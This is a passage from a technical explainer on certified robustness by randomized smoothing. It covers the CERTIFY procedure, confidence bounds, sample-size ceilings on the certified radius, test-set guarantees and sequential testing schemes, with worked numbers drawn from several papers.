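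In high dimensions, even small differences in σ matter. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.50 has a length of about 27.7, and noise with σ = 0.45 has a length of about 24.9. Each length varies by only about a third of a unit, so the noisy samples lie in two thin shells that hardly overlap, even when the shells have the same centre. A worst-case f could return A on the outer shell and B on the inner one. Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far σ can fall between x and a neighbouring point before the vote share at x guarantees nothing about that neighbour. For p_A = 0.999, σ at the neighbour must be at least 95.3 percent of its value at x on CIFAR-10, and at least 99.4 percent on ImageNet. A useful radius requires the two values of σ to be even closer.

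Their own repair lets σ vary, but only very slowly. They set σ according to how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours in the training set, and cap the rate of change at 1 or 2 percent per unit of distance. The cap limits how large or small σ can be at any given distance from x, and checking these two extremes is enough. The resulting certificates are valid, but for the same σ and vote share at x, the radius is never larger than the ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the method certified more than a constant σ when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, and generally less when it was 0.50. Numerical problems kept them from running it on ImageNet.

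Another approach is to store earlier inputs. Wang and colleagues, and later Alfarra and colleagues, reserve a region around each test image as it arrives and apply one fixed rule throughout that region. Súkeník and colleagues object that the classifier then depends on the order of its inputs, which an attacker might manipulate. Two phones with the same software could also issue contradictory certificates unless they shared what they had stored.

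Sun and colleagues avoid the need for memory by certifying the choice of σ as well. A first smoothed classifier, with its own fixed noise level, picks σ from a short list such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Its certificate shows that the choice stays the same within some radius R_σ. Within that radius, the whole system is identical to an ordinary smoothed classifier with its own certified radius R_c, so the system's answer is constant out to the smaller of R_σ and R_c. The severe limits on varying σ do not apply because σ is constant inside this ball. Both certificates rely on sampling, and their failure probabilities add up, so Sun and colleagues give each half of α.

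This repair is sound and adds about 60 percent to the computing time. Its benefit on ImageNet is modest. After further training of the classifier, the system certified 60.6 percent of images at radius 0.5 and 17.0 percent at radius 2.0. Without that training, a constant σ of 0.5 certified 64.4 percent and zero at those radii, and a constant σ of 1.0 certified 47.8 percent and 24.0 percent. One of the two constant noise levels did better than the system at every radius compared. The system does, however, perform reasonably at both small and large radii without requiring a single σ to be chosen in advance.

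Hase, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness*, allow σ to change within the ball. A neural network proposes σ for many noisy copies of the image, and the system uses the median proposal. A version of the smoothing argument then limits how far any perturbation shorter than a length D can move this median. They compute the radius for every sampled σ within those limits and keep the smallest, capped at D. If any of these σ values leads to a wrong class or an abstention, the radius is zero. A complete proof must also cover values of σ between the sampled ones.

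Another option is to combine several smoothed classifiers in a cascade, as *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) does. Each classifier has a constant σ, and if one abstains, the input passes to the next. A certificate for an answer from the second stage must also show that the first stage would not return a different answer anywhere in the ball.

### Robust but wrong

CERTIFY never uses the correct label, so it certifies wrong answers in the same way as right ones. In the breakdown by Súkeník and colleagues, 24 percent of the inputs at σ = 1.00 received a wrong class with a positive radius. Choosing σ to maximize the radius can make such errors more likely. In the disc example, f assigns the origin to class 1, but if the search there starts from a σ at which class 0 already leads, the radius grows without limit as σ increases.

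An attacker can also cause this deliberately. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) made changes to images that were much larger, in Euclidean length, than the certified radius but left the images looking natural. The smoothed classifier misclassified the altered images, and the procedure issued certificates for them. On CIFAR-10, their certified radii were larger on average than those of the unaltered images. On ImageNet, the radii were about the same at the lowest noise level and smaller at the others.

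Ghiasi and colleagues call these certificates "spoofed" but stress that they remain technically correct. The altered image lies outside the certified ball of the original, so the original certificate does not cover it. The new certificate correctly shows that g returns the same wrong class for every image within the certified radius of the altered image. If someone made the altered image from an image that g classifies differently, the perturbation must therefore have been larger than that radius. A large radius is no evidence that the label is right.

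## Where does the 99.9 percent confidence come from?

For a real network, the top-class probability p_A is unknown, so CERTIFY computes a lower confidence bound on it from samples and converts the bound into a radius. With α = 0.001, the bound exceeds the true p_A in at most one run in a thousand, which is where the 99.9 percent comes from.

### CERTIFY, step by step

The procedure needs the base classifier f, the input x, the noise level σ, two sample sizes n₀ and n, and α. With the settings that Cohen and colleagues used, it runs as follows:

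1. Draw n₀ = 100 noisy copies of x, run f on each, and take the most frequent class as a guess at the leading class.
2. Set those votes aside. Draw n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the number k on which f returns the guessed class.
3. From k, n and α, compute a lower confidence bound p_L on the probability that f returns the guessed class.
4. If p_L is greater than 1/2, return the guessed class and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p_L). Otherwise abstain.

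A hundred copies are usually enough for the guess because, as Cohen and colleagues observed, f tends to return the same class on most noisy copies. The guess can be wrong when the vote is closer. If two classes have true shares of 60 and 40 percent, the first sample gives the wrong guess about 2 percent of the time. The wrong class then gets about 40,000 of the 100,000 votes in the second sample, p_L is well below one half, and CERTIFY abstains. A wrong guess can therefore prevent a certificate that the right guess might have earned, but it almost never leads to a false one.

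### The lower confidence bound

If f returns the guessed class with probability p on each copy, independently of the others, then the count k follows the binomial distribution. The probability of at least k votes out of n is

P( Bin(n, p) ≥ k ) = Σ_{j=k}^{n} C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^{n−j}

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j copies out of n. This formula takes p and gives the probability of a count. We have a count and want to know about p, so we have to use it in reverse. Clopper and Pearson published the standard way to do so in 1934. Take each candidate value of p in turn and calculate how probable a count as high as the observed one would be. For the stop sign, with 99,000 votes out of 100,000, this gives:

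| Candidate value of p_A | Probability of 99,000 votes or more |
|---|---|
| 0.9880 | about one in a billion |
| 0.9890 | 0.0011 |
| 0.9895 | 0.06 |
| 0.9900 | 0.51 |

If p_A were 0.9880, we would practically never see 99,000 votes, so we can reject that value. We reject every candidate for which the probability is α or less. The probability rises with p, so the rejected values all lie below a single cutoff, and this cutoff is the Clopper–Pearson lower bound:

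P( Bin(n, p_L) ≥ k ) = α

Here p_L is about 0.98899, which gives the stop sign its radius of 1.145. The raw share, 0.99 in this run, is higher than the true p_A in roughly half of all runs, so the radius of 1.163 computed from it would have only about 50 percent confidence.

The bound is too high with probability at most α. Let p be the true value. The bound exceeds p only when the count is so high that we reject p, which means that, if the true value is p, a count at least that high has probability at most α. Let k* be the lowest count that leads to rejection. The bound is too high exactly when the count is at least k*, which happens with probability at most α. This holds for every p, so we don't need to know p.

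The equation has no simple closed-form solution, but standard software solves it. *Double Down on Defense* uses an equivalent form, the α-quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. Cohen and colleagues' code calls a library function that returns a two-sided interval and assigns half the failure probability to each end. They need only the lower end, so they pass 2α to the function.

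### Why the guess needs its own sample

The first hundred votes are drawn separately and then thrown away because using the large sample to choose the leading class as well causes trouble when two classes are nearly tied. Suppose f is a two-class linear classifier and x lies almost exactly on its boundary. Each class gets about half the votes, and the true robust radius is practically zero.

With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a class needs about 50,490 votes for its lower bound to exceed one half. Each of the two classes has about a 0.001 probability of getting that many by chance. If we pick the winner and compute its bound from the same votes, we issue a false certificate when either class reaches that count. Both can't reach it at once, so the probabilities add up to 0.002, twice the stated failure rate. If we choose the class using a separate sample, only that class can produce a false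 certificate, and the probability is 0.001 again.

Doubling is the worst case for the short radius formula, because a false majority becomes much less likely when more than two classes share the votes. When one class has 99 percent of the votes, the mistake makes no practical difference, since no other class could realistically win. Still, it occurs in published algorithms. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) both give a version of CERTIFY that draws a single sample and uses it for both purposes. One could keep the single sample and compute the bound with α/2 instead, which would reduce the stop sign's radius only from 1.145 to 1.144.

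### The guarantee

Proposition 2 of Cohen and colleagues states what CERTIFY guarantees. With probability at least 1 − α over the random draws in CERTIFY, either CERTIFY abstains, or it returns a class c and a radius R such that

g(x + δ) = c for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R

CERTIFY picks a class c from the first sample and computes a bound p_L from a fresh second sample. Whichever class it picks, there is a probability of at least 1 − α that p_L is no higher than the true probability of c. CERTIFY returns an answer only if p_L exceeds one half. If the bound holds, c has a true probability of at least p_L and every other class has at most 1 − p_L, so by Theorem 1, g returns c at every point closer to x than σΦ⁻¹(p_L).

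Only the first sentence involves chance, so the 0.1 percent covers only the case where an unlucky second sample makes p_L higher than the true probability. Even then, the certificate may still be true, because g is often robust beyond the radius the formula gives.

### The ceiling on the radius

Suppose now that all n copies get the same vote. The sum above then has only one term, and the equation for the bound becomes p_Lⁿ = α, so p_L = α^(1/n). No count can give a higher bound, and the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

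R_max = σ Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

The table compares this ceiling with the radius for an input on which 99 percent of the copies agree, both with α = 0.001.

| Number of copies n | Radius if 99% agree | Radius if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| No limit | 2.33σ | no limit |

In the middle column, the radius is within about 5 percent of its final value by 10,000 copies, so adding more helps little. In the right-hand column, the radius keeps growing, but very slowly. If f returns the same class everywhere, g is robust against perturbations of any length, yet 100,000 unanimous votes certify a radius of only 3.81σ. With n unanimous votes, one can't rule out that f returns another class on about 6.9/n of the noisy copies, where 6.9 is the natural logarithm of 1/α. Halving this share takes twice as many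 copies, and each halving adds less to the radius than the one before.

Cohen and colleagues write that certifying a radius of 4σ takes roughly 10⁵ samples. Their formula gives about 218,000, which is the same order of magnitude but about twice as many. For a radius of 5σ, it gives about 24 million.

Reducing α shrinks the certified radius only slightly. With 100,000 copies, going from one in a thousand to one in a million, or from 99.9 to 99.9999 percent confidence, lowers the ceiling from 3.81σ to 3.64σ. The ceiling depends on α and n only through the ratio ln(1/α)/n, and ln(1,000,000) is exactly twice ln(1,000), so this change in α has the same effect on the ceiling as using half as many copies. For the stop sign, the radius would fall from 1.145 to 1.135. Cohen and colleagues varied α in an ImageNet experiment and likewise found that certified accuracy hardly depended on it.

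Papers usually plot certified accuracy against the radius, and the ceiling also explains why the curve falls gently and then drops suddenly to zero. In the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues for σ = 0.50, CERTIFY certified correct answers for 29 percent of images at radius 1.5 and for none at radius 2.0. The ceiling at this noise level is 0.5 × 3.81, or about 1.91. Many images have unanimous or nearly unanimous votes, which put their certified radii at or just below the ceiling, so the curve drops there whether or not g is robust at larger radii. The same paper's summary table mistakenly lists σ = 0.50 as the best noise level at radius 2.0, with 19 percent certified accuracy, which is impossible with 100,000 copies. The detailed results in the appendix assign the 19 percent to σ = 1.00.

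A reported radius can thus depend more on the sample size than on the classifier. *Double Down on Defense* tests smoothed perceptual hashes with σ = 0.10, n = 5,000 and α = 0.001, and the largest radius these settings allow is 0.2993. For seven of the eight hashes, the mean certified radius over 300 image pairs was 0.2993, so the votes must have been unanimous for practically every pair. One of the seven had also declared a match for every pair of unrelated images in a separate test. Always answering "match" makes a system perfectly robust but useless, and this hash got the same radius as the other six. With n = 100,000 and the same unanimous votes, all seven radii would have been about 0.38.

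### Tighter estimates from the same copies

CERTIFY could recover some radius by using the long formula, which needs an upper bound on p_B as well as the lower bound on p_A. Both bounds must hold at once, so they share the failure probability. According to *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, the long formula helps most when σ is large, because the votes are more spread out.

Sharing α reduces the certified radius very little, for the reason given above. Voráček compared the two methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and a total α of 0.001. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the short formula and 0.61 with the long one, and how α was divided made no significant difference. It is enough to compute the upper bound for the class with the second-highest count, even if that class isn't the true runner-up. In that case, it got at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so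 its upper bound is at least as high and the certificate remains valid.

A smaller loss comes from the Clopper–Pearson bound itself. Statisticians often call it "exact", but Voráček points out that it is conservative, meaning that it usually fails less often than α allows. In his example, with two noisy copies and α = 0.05, the bound is 0 if neither copy gets a vote for the class, 0.025 if one does, and 0.224 if both do. If the true p is 0.5, none of these bounds exceeds it, so the method never fails, even though α allows failure 5 percent of the time. This happens because n copies allow only n + 1 different counts, and hence only n + 1 different bounds. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound can never fail if p_A is above 0.99993. Inputs with a p_A this high are the ones whose radii the ceiling limits.

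Voráček's remedy, which follows an idea that Stevens published in 1950, is to add a little more randomness. After counting the votes, draw a number W between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and solve

P( Bin(n, p_L) > k ) + W · P( Bin(n, p_L) = k ) = α

With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and any smaller W gives a higher one. In the example with two copies, when both vote for the class, the equation is W·p_L² = 0.05. If the true p is 0.5, the bound is too high only when both copies vote for the class and W is below 0.2. These events have probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, so the failure probability is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is exactly the allowed α. Voráček proves that the failure probability equals α for every true p, and that no other method with the same α rules out values below the true p more often.

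The randomized bound increases the radius modestly. With 100,000 unanimous votes, it gives a radius of at least 3.84σ half the time and at least 3.91σ one time in ten, compared with 3.81σ for the ordinary bound. The sudden drop in the accuracy curves becomes a short tail, because each image gets its own W. But the extra radius comes from using the part of the failure allowance that the ordinary method leaves unused. In one unanimous count out of a thousand, W falls below α, so no p_L below 1 solves the equation and the formula places no limit on the radius. Two people with identical votes can also report different radii. A developer who wants a slightly larger radius may prefer to draw more copies.

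### What 100,000 copies cost

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. At 110 seconds each, the 500 ImageNet images they certified for each noise level take about 15 hours. Park and colleagues calculate that all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours at the same speed.

Newer measurements of the same task are hard to find, and Park and colleagues still relied on the 2019 timing in June 2026. Voráček's 2024 experiments on CIFAR-10 processed between 10,000 and 16,000 noisy copies per second, so 100,000 copies would take about 6 to 10 seconds. He used a different network from Cohen's, so we can learn little about how much the hardware has improved by comparing their timings. The number of copies matters more than the speed of any one card, and a network that takes ten times as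 long per copy also takes ten times as long per certificate.

### Getting by with fewer copies

For many purposes, 100,000 copies are far more than necessary. Voráček notes that researchers usually fix α and n but don't control the probability of failing to certify an input that is robust enough. This probability is very small when the true share is far from the threshold. If the true share is 0.5 and we only want to know whether it is above 0.4, 1,000 copies reduce the probability of a wrong answer to about two in a billion. To decide only whether an input is robust at one given radius, a procedure that stops once the votes are decisive needs a few hundred to a few thousand copies on average.

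Seferis and colleagues asked in their 2024 paper how much radius one loses by simply choosing a smaller n. Their analysis starts from an approximation to the Clopper–Pearson bound. If p̂ is the observed share of votes, then

p_L ≈ p̂ − z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n )

where z is the standard normal quantile for 1 − α, about 3.09 for α = 0.001. For the stop sign this gives 0.98903, very close to the exact 0.98899. They insert the bound into an approximate formula for Φ⁻¹ and average over images whose p_A lies between 0.8 and 1. The average radius then comes out at about 1 − 1.64z/√n times its value for unlimited copies. According to this formula, 1,000 copies cost 16 percent of the radius and 100 copies cost 51 percent. The noise level σ cancels out.

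They tested this on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had released, using every twentieth CIFAR-10 test image and every hundredth ImageNet image. Some of the average radii they measured were:

| Data and noise level | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
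| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

Going from 10,000 copies to 1,000 reduces the average radius by 13 to 17 percent in the CIFAR-10 rows and 24 to 30 percent in the ImageNet rows. Going down to 100 roughly halves it in all four rows, so the "100× sample efficiency" in the paper's title requires accepting about half the radius. The certificates still have the same 99.9 percent confidence with fewer copies, apart from the small error due to the shared sample.

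The formula underestimates the loss for images on which f is almost unanimous, because its derivation assumes that p_A is not close to 1. If p_A is 0.9999, the true radius is 3.72σ. With 1,000 copies, the largest radius that can be certified is 2.46σ, so the loss is at least 34 percent, about twice what the formula predicts. Whether this matters depends on the radius one needs. With σ = 0.5, 99 votes out of 100 already certify a radius of 0.67, so a developer who only needs 0.5 gains nothing from the other 99,900 copies. Someone who wants to report the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 still needs them.

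The case for small samples is strongest when each run of the base classifier is slow. In their 2025 paper, Seferis and colleagues apply smoothing to vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and write an answer. If an answer takes one second, 100,000 of them take almost 28 hours. They add noise to the image only, and have a second language model label each answer as harmful or harmless, so that the votes fall into two classes. They also extend the 2024 analysis to less restrictive assumptions about how p_A varies between inputs, and again conclude that cutting the number of copies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 reduces the radius only slightly. Judging by the measurements in the table, "slightly" understates the loss at the upper end of that range.

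The labelling model also makes errors. Suppose it mislabels harmful and harmless answers with the same probability ε. If q is the lower bound computed from the labels, the corresponding bound on the true share is (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With q = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this is about 0.969, which is higher than q because random mislabelling moves any majority towards one half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is safe to use without knowing ε, as long as q is above one half and ε below it. But this depends on the errors being equally likely in both directions. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the answers are harmless, and that the labelling model's only mistake is to label 30 percent of the harmful ones as harmless. Then 58 percent of the labels are "harmless", and with enough copies CERTIFY returns "harmless" with a positive radius although most of the answers are harmful. That certificate is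 valid if the two models together are treated as the base classifier, because their most frequent output is "harmless". It isn't valid for the answers themselves, and drawing more copies makes CERTIFY more likely to return this wrong result.

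## What does 99.9 percent mean for one certificate, and for a whole test set?

For one certificate, the 99.9 percent describes the procedure that produced it. If someone ran CERTIFY repeatedly on the same image, with fresh noise each time, at most about one run in a thousand would issue a false certificate. In a test set, each image has up to a one in a thousand chance of receiving a false certificate, so the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 images can be as high as ten.

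### One certificate

If the stop sign's true top-class probability is exactly 0.99, then with σ = 0.5 the corresponding radius is 1.163. Over a million runs, most of the radii CERTIFY reports would lie between 1.13 and 1.16, and about a thousand would exceed 1.163. These thousand are the failures that α allows for, although g may well be robust out to the larger reported radius anyway.

Someone who has run CERTIFY once has one of these million results and can't tell whether the certificate is true or false. It must be one or the other, because g either returns "stop sign" throughout the ball or it doesn't. In the frequentist reading of confidence, the probability describes the method over repeated use. Voráček adopts this reading and notes that confidence intervals give no guarantee after the fact for any individual estimate.

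CERTIFY makes no assumption about how common images with each value of p_A are, so its one-in-a-thousand limit holds for every image, as long as nobody chose the image after seeing the noise. But without knowing how common those images are, we cannot say that this particular certificate has a 99.9 percent probability of being true.

### Rarely issued, often false

The failure probability α limits how often CERTIFY issues a false certificate, but not the share of issued certificates that are false. The two rates differ widely when CERTIFY almost always abstains.

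Suppose f is a two-class linear classifier, for which the radius formula is exact, and x lies so close to the boundary that the leading class has 50.1 percent of the votes and the other class 49.9 percent. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, a million runs would turn out roughly like this:

| Result | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| CERTIFY abstains | 996,500 |
| CERTIFY issues a true certificate | 3,000 |
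| CERTIFY issues a false certificate | 550 |

About 500 of the false certificates have the right class but too large a radius, and the other 50 have the wrong class. Those 50 come from the nearly half a million runs in which the losing class happened to be ahead after the first hundred votes. Any certificate issued in those runs is false, because g returns the other class at x itself.

The procedure meets its guarantee, because 550 false certificates in a million runs is less than one in a thousand. But about one in six of the certificates it issued is false. For the stop sign, the fraction of runs that issue a false certificate is nearly the same as the fraction of issued certificates that are false, because practically every run issues a certificate.

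The false certificates in this example do little harm because their radii are only a few thousandths of σ, but the same thing can happen at larger radii. Suppose a user with σ = 0.5 accepts only certificates with a radius of at least 0.5, which requires a top-class probability of 0.841. If the true value is 0.840 and the formula is exact, every certificate the user accepts for the image is false, although fewer than one run in 50,000 produces a certificate the user would accept. A company that publishes a list of certified images and leaves out the abstentions therefore can't promise that 99.9 percent of the list is correct.

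### From one image to a test set

Expected failures add across images, so with α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 0.5 on 500 images and at most 10 on 10,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one false certificate among 500 images can reach 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Among 10,000 images, at least one is nearly certain in the worst case.

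These figures are upper bounds, and the true ones are probably much lower. At a given radius, a false certificate is likely only for an image whose p_A is just below the value that radius requires, and most images have a p_A far from that value.

Cohen and colleagues nevertheless work out what one can safely claim for a test set of m images. The certified accuracy at radius r is the share of these images that g classifies correctly and robustly out to r. Nobody can observe this share directly. One can only count the images, Y in number, for which CERTIFY returned the correct class and a large enough radius. The paper calls Y/m the approximate certified accuracy. Its Theorem 6 states that, with probability at least 1 − ρ over the sampling,

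certified accuracy ≥ (1/(1 − α)) · ( Y/m − α − √( 2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ) / m ) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m) )

Here ρ is a second failure probability, for the statement about the whole test set. The proof uses the fact that false certificates can come only from images on which g is not both correct and robust at radius r, and each such image produces one with probability at most α. If the sampling is independent from image to image, Bernstein's inequality limits how far the number of false certificates can rise above its average, except with probability at most ρ. Subtracting the resulting bound on false certificates from Y gives a lower bound on the number of images on which g is correct and robust at radius r.

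Cohen and colleagues certified 245 of 500 ImageNet images, or 49 percent, at radius 0.5. With α = ρ = 0.001, the three subtracted terms are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points, and the lower bound is 48.0 percent, or 240 images. Counting gives nearly the same result. The number of false certificates is at most the number of failures in 500 independent trials that each fail with probability 0.001, and the probability of more than four such failures is below 0.0002. So at least 241 of the 245 certificates are true, with better than 99.9 percent confidence.

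The correction shrinks as the test set grows. On all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, a count of 43 percent becomes a lower bound of 42.8 percent. Cohen and colleagues plotted the corrected and uncorrected curves for 500 ImageNet images at σ = 0.25, found that they almost overlap, and left the correction out of their main results.

The bound holds for each radius separately. A reader who looks at the curve and then picks its most impressive point has, in effect, tested many radii. Dividing ρ by ten allows a joint claim about ten radii and lowers the 48.0 percent in the example to 47.7 percent.

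### One failure probability for the whole test set

A simpler claim would be that, with 99.9 percent confidence, every certificate in the test set is true. To support this claim for 10,000 images, one can run CERTIFY on each image with α = 0.001/10,000, or one in ten million. By the union bound, the probability that at least one certificate is false is no more than the sum of the probabilities that each is false, which is at most 0.001.

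This reduces the certified radii only slightly. With 100,000 copies, the largest radius that CERTIFY can return falls from 3.81σ to 3.60σ, and the stop sign's radius falls from 1.145 to 1.133. Restoring the 3.81σ maximum takes about 233,000 copies per image. The claim now covers every radius on the accuracy curve at once, as well as any list of certified images that someone later picks out.

Another advantage of the union bound over Theorem 6 is that it doesn't require the failures to be independent. They aren't independent if the tester uses the same noise for all images. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) proposes doing this to save time, because its method of drawing noise avoids rounding errors but is slow. With new noise for every image, certification took 31.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, and 129 seconds per ImageNet image with only 10,000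 copies. Reusing the same noise reduced these times to 9.9 and 8.7 seconds.

Each certificate remains valid, because for any one image the reused noise is as random as new noise would be. The expected number of false certificates doesn't change either. But the failures may now occur together. Voráček and Hein acknowledge this and reply that the literature doesn't require independence. That is right for individual certificates, but the proof of Theorem 6 requires independence.

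Suppose a test set has ten scenes, each with 50 almost identical video frames, and every frame gets the same noise. The 50 frames of a scene then receive almost the same votes, and their certificates are true or false together. In the worst case, each scene's certificates are false with probability 0.001, so there is about a 1 percent chance that at least 50 certificates in the test set are false. Theorem 6 would have allowed for about five false certificates, with a 0.1 percent chance of more. A tester who reuses noise can still use the union bound to make a claim about the whole test set.

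### The choice of test images

The claims so far are about one particular set of images. Most readers want to know how the classifier would do on new images from the same source. An estimate of that also depends on which test images were chosen, and this choice usually affects the estimate more than the noise does.

Certification takes so much computation that researchers often test only 500 images. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, tested 500 from ImageNet and 500 from CIFAR-10. If 49 percent of 500 randomly chosen images pass, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about 4.4 points either way. The correction in Theorem 6 was only one point, even at 99.9 percent confidence.

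A tester can reduce this margin by certifying more images, but not by drawing more noisy copies of each one. Certifying 500 images with 100,000 copies each takes 50 million copies, which is enough to certify 5,000 images with 10,000 copies each. That would shrink the margin to about 1.4 points, but the certified radii would be somewhat smaller and the largest radius that could be certified would be lower. This seems the better use of computing time for a classifier whose users care about moderate radii.

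When two classifiers are tested on the same images, part of this error cancels, but small differences still depend on very few images. Horváth and colleagues study ensembles, which average the outputs of several networks before choosing the class. For one training method, an ensemble of ten networks raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 48.8 to 49.4 percent, a gain of three images out of 500. For networks trained simply on noisy images, it rose from 42.2 to 49.8 percent, a gain of 38 images, which is hard to attribute to chance.

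### Trying again

The limit of one in a thousand applies to a single run of CERTIFY. If the procedure abstains on an image and the developer runs it again, the new run has its own chance of producing a false certificate. For an image on the boundary of a two-class linear classifier, this chance is about 0.001 per run, so the chance of at least one false certificate is 9.5 percent over 100 runs and 63 percent over 1,000. The chance also grows if the developer runs CERTIFY many times and keeps only the largest radius.

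Adding more copies to an unsuccessful run causes the same problem, though less obviously. As Voráček points out, someone who finds that 100,000 copies are not enough has already used up the whole failure probability and can't carry out another test. If the developer draws another 100,000, pools all the votes and computes a new bound with α = 0.001, a false certificate has had two chances to occur, and its total probability can be as high as 0.002. A developer who keeps adding copies and checking until a certificate appears will eventually get one even for an image on the boundary. This is because, by the law of the iterated logarithm, the running share of votes eventually strays from the true value by more than any fixed number of standard errors.

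Checking early could make most of the copies unnecessary, but checking more than once preserves the guarantee only if one plans the checks in advance and divides α among them.

### Checking in stages

Horváth and colleagues do this with a procedure called CERTIFYADP. The user fixes a target radius r in advance and asks only whether the certificate reaches it. After guessing the leading class as CERTIFY does, the procedure works through up to four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 fresh copies. At each stage it does one of three things:

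- If the lower confidence bound, computed with α/4, is high enough for radius r, it issues the certificate.
- If an upper confidence bound shows that p_A is too low for radius r, it gives up.
- Otherwise it moves on to the next stage, and after the last stage it abstains.

By the union bound, the probability of a false certificate over all four stages is at most α. The probability of giving up too early has a separate limit, β, and this mistake only loses a certificate that more copies might have produced. The last stage uses 120,000 copies instead of 100,000 to make up for the smaller α, so the largest radius the procedure can certify is practically the same as with CERTIFY.

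The savings depend on the target. With σ = 0.25 and networks trained on noisy CIFAR-10 images, Horváth and colleagues found that the stages settled the following shares of the images:

| Target radius | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 120,000 copies | Average saving in copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75.4% | 16.0% | 5.6% | 3.0% | 20-fold |
| 0.75 | 48.8% | 11.6% | 29.4% | 10.2% | 6-fold |

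At radius 0.25, p_A must exceed 0.841, and 96 votes out of 100 are enough to show that it does, even at error level α/4. At radius 0.75, p_A must exceed 0.9987. A thousand unanimous votes at error level α/4 give a lower bound of only 0.992, so the first two stages can reject an image but cannot certify one. Horváth and colleagues report that they cut computation by up to 55-fold for an ensemble at small radii, with no loss of certified accuracy.

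### Confidence sequences

Voráček objects that CERTIFYADP always abstains if the last stage is not enough, and that dividing α evenly is wasteful when the number of copies is small. He instead uses a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for p_A after every vote. With probability at least 1 − α, all of these intervals contain the true value, however long the sequence runs. The user can therefore check the interval and stop at any time, or decide after 100,000 copies to draw more.

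It may seem impossible to divide a fixed α among infinitely many checks, but the shares only have to shrink fast enough. In Voráček's first construction, the interval changes only when the number of copies reaches a power of two. At 2^k copies, the check gets a failure probability of

α / ( k(k + 1) )

The shares are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, which add up to α. Between checks, the most recent interval still applies. By the seventeenth check, at 131,072 copies, the share has fallen to α/306. If all votes so far agree, the certified radius is then 3.73σ, compared with 3.88σ if a single check had been planned at that point. Being free to stop or continue therefore reduces the radius by about 4 percent. Voráček proves that the intervals shrink at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor. In his experiments he checked more often, each time the number of copies had grown by a tenth, with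 a matching schedule for α.

His second construction imagines a gambler. To test whether p_A could have some value p, the gambler starts with one dollar and bets on each vote in turn, placing a fraction q of the money on the vote going to the class and the rest on its going elsewhere. A correct bet on the class pays 1/p times the stake, and a correct bet against it pays 1/(1 − p) times the stake. If p is the true value, the gambler's average wealth after a vote is

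p · (q/p) + (1 − p) · ( (1 − q)/(1 − p) ) = 1

times the wealth before it, whatever q is. The game is fair, and by a result called Ville's inequality the chance that the gambler ever turns one dollar into 1/α dollars is at most α. So if the wealth reaches 1,000 dollars, one can reject p at α = 0.001. It doesn't matter when this happens or how often anyone looked.

The gambler wins fastest by setting q to the true p_A, which is unknown. Voráček estimates it from the votes so far, setting q to (H + ½)/(t + 1) after H of t votes have gone to the class. If the first few votes all agree, the extra half keeps the gambler from staking everything on that outcome and going bankrupt when the other one comes up.

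Suppose every vote goes to the class and we want to reject p = ½. The first bet is even, so the wealth stays at 1 dollar. The second bet has q = 0.75 and raises the wealth to 1.50 dollars, the third raises it to 2.50, and after 13 votes it is about 1,270. A test with a single check planned in advance would need 10 unanimous votes. The bets don't depend on p, so the same sequence works for every candidate value, and a simple search finds the values not rejected.

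Voráček compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 by measuring the average number of copies each needed to decide whether an image is certifiably robust at a given radius. He then retrained the network and repeated the experiment.

| Network and radius | Horváth and colleagues | Powers-of-growth schedule | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| First network, 2.0 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |
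| Retrained network, 0.5 | 4,150 | 2,665 | 2,206 |
| Retrained network, 2.0 | 4,760 | 3,717 | 3,932 |

At radius 0.5, betting needed about a quarter as many copies as CERTIFYADP on the first network and about half as many on the second. Most of the saving relative to 100,000 copies comes from checking early, whichever method is used. The saving is smaller when the goal is to estimate the radius rather than check whether it reaches a target. To narrow the interval for p_A to a width of 0.01 at 99.9 percent confidence, both of Voráček's methods needed almost 200,000 copies on average.

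A confidence sequence covers repeated checks on one image. For a claim about a whole test set, the tester still has to divide α among the images or apply a correction like the one in Theorem 6.

### A label for every pixel

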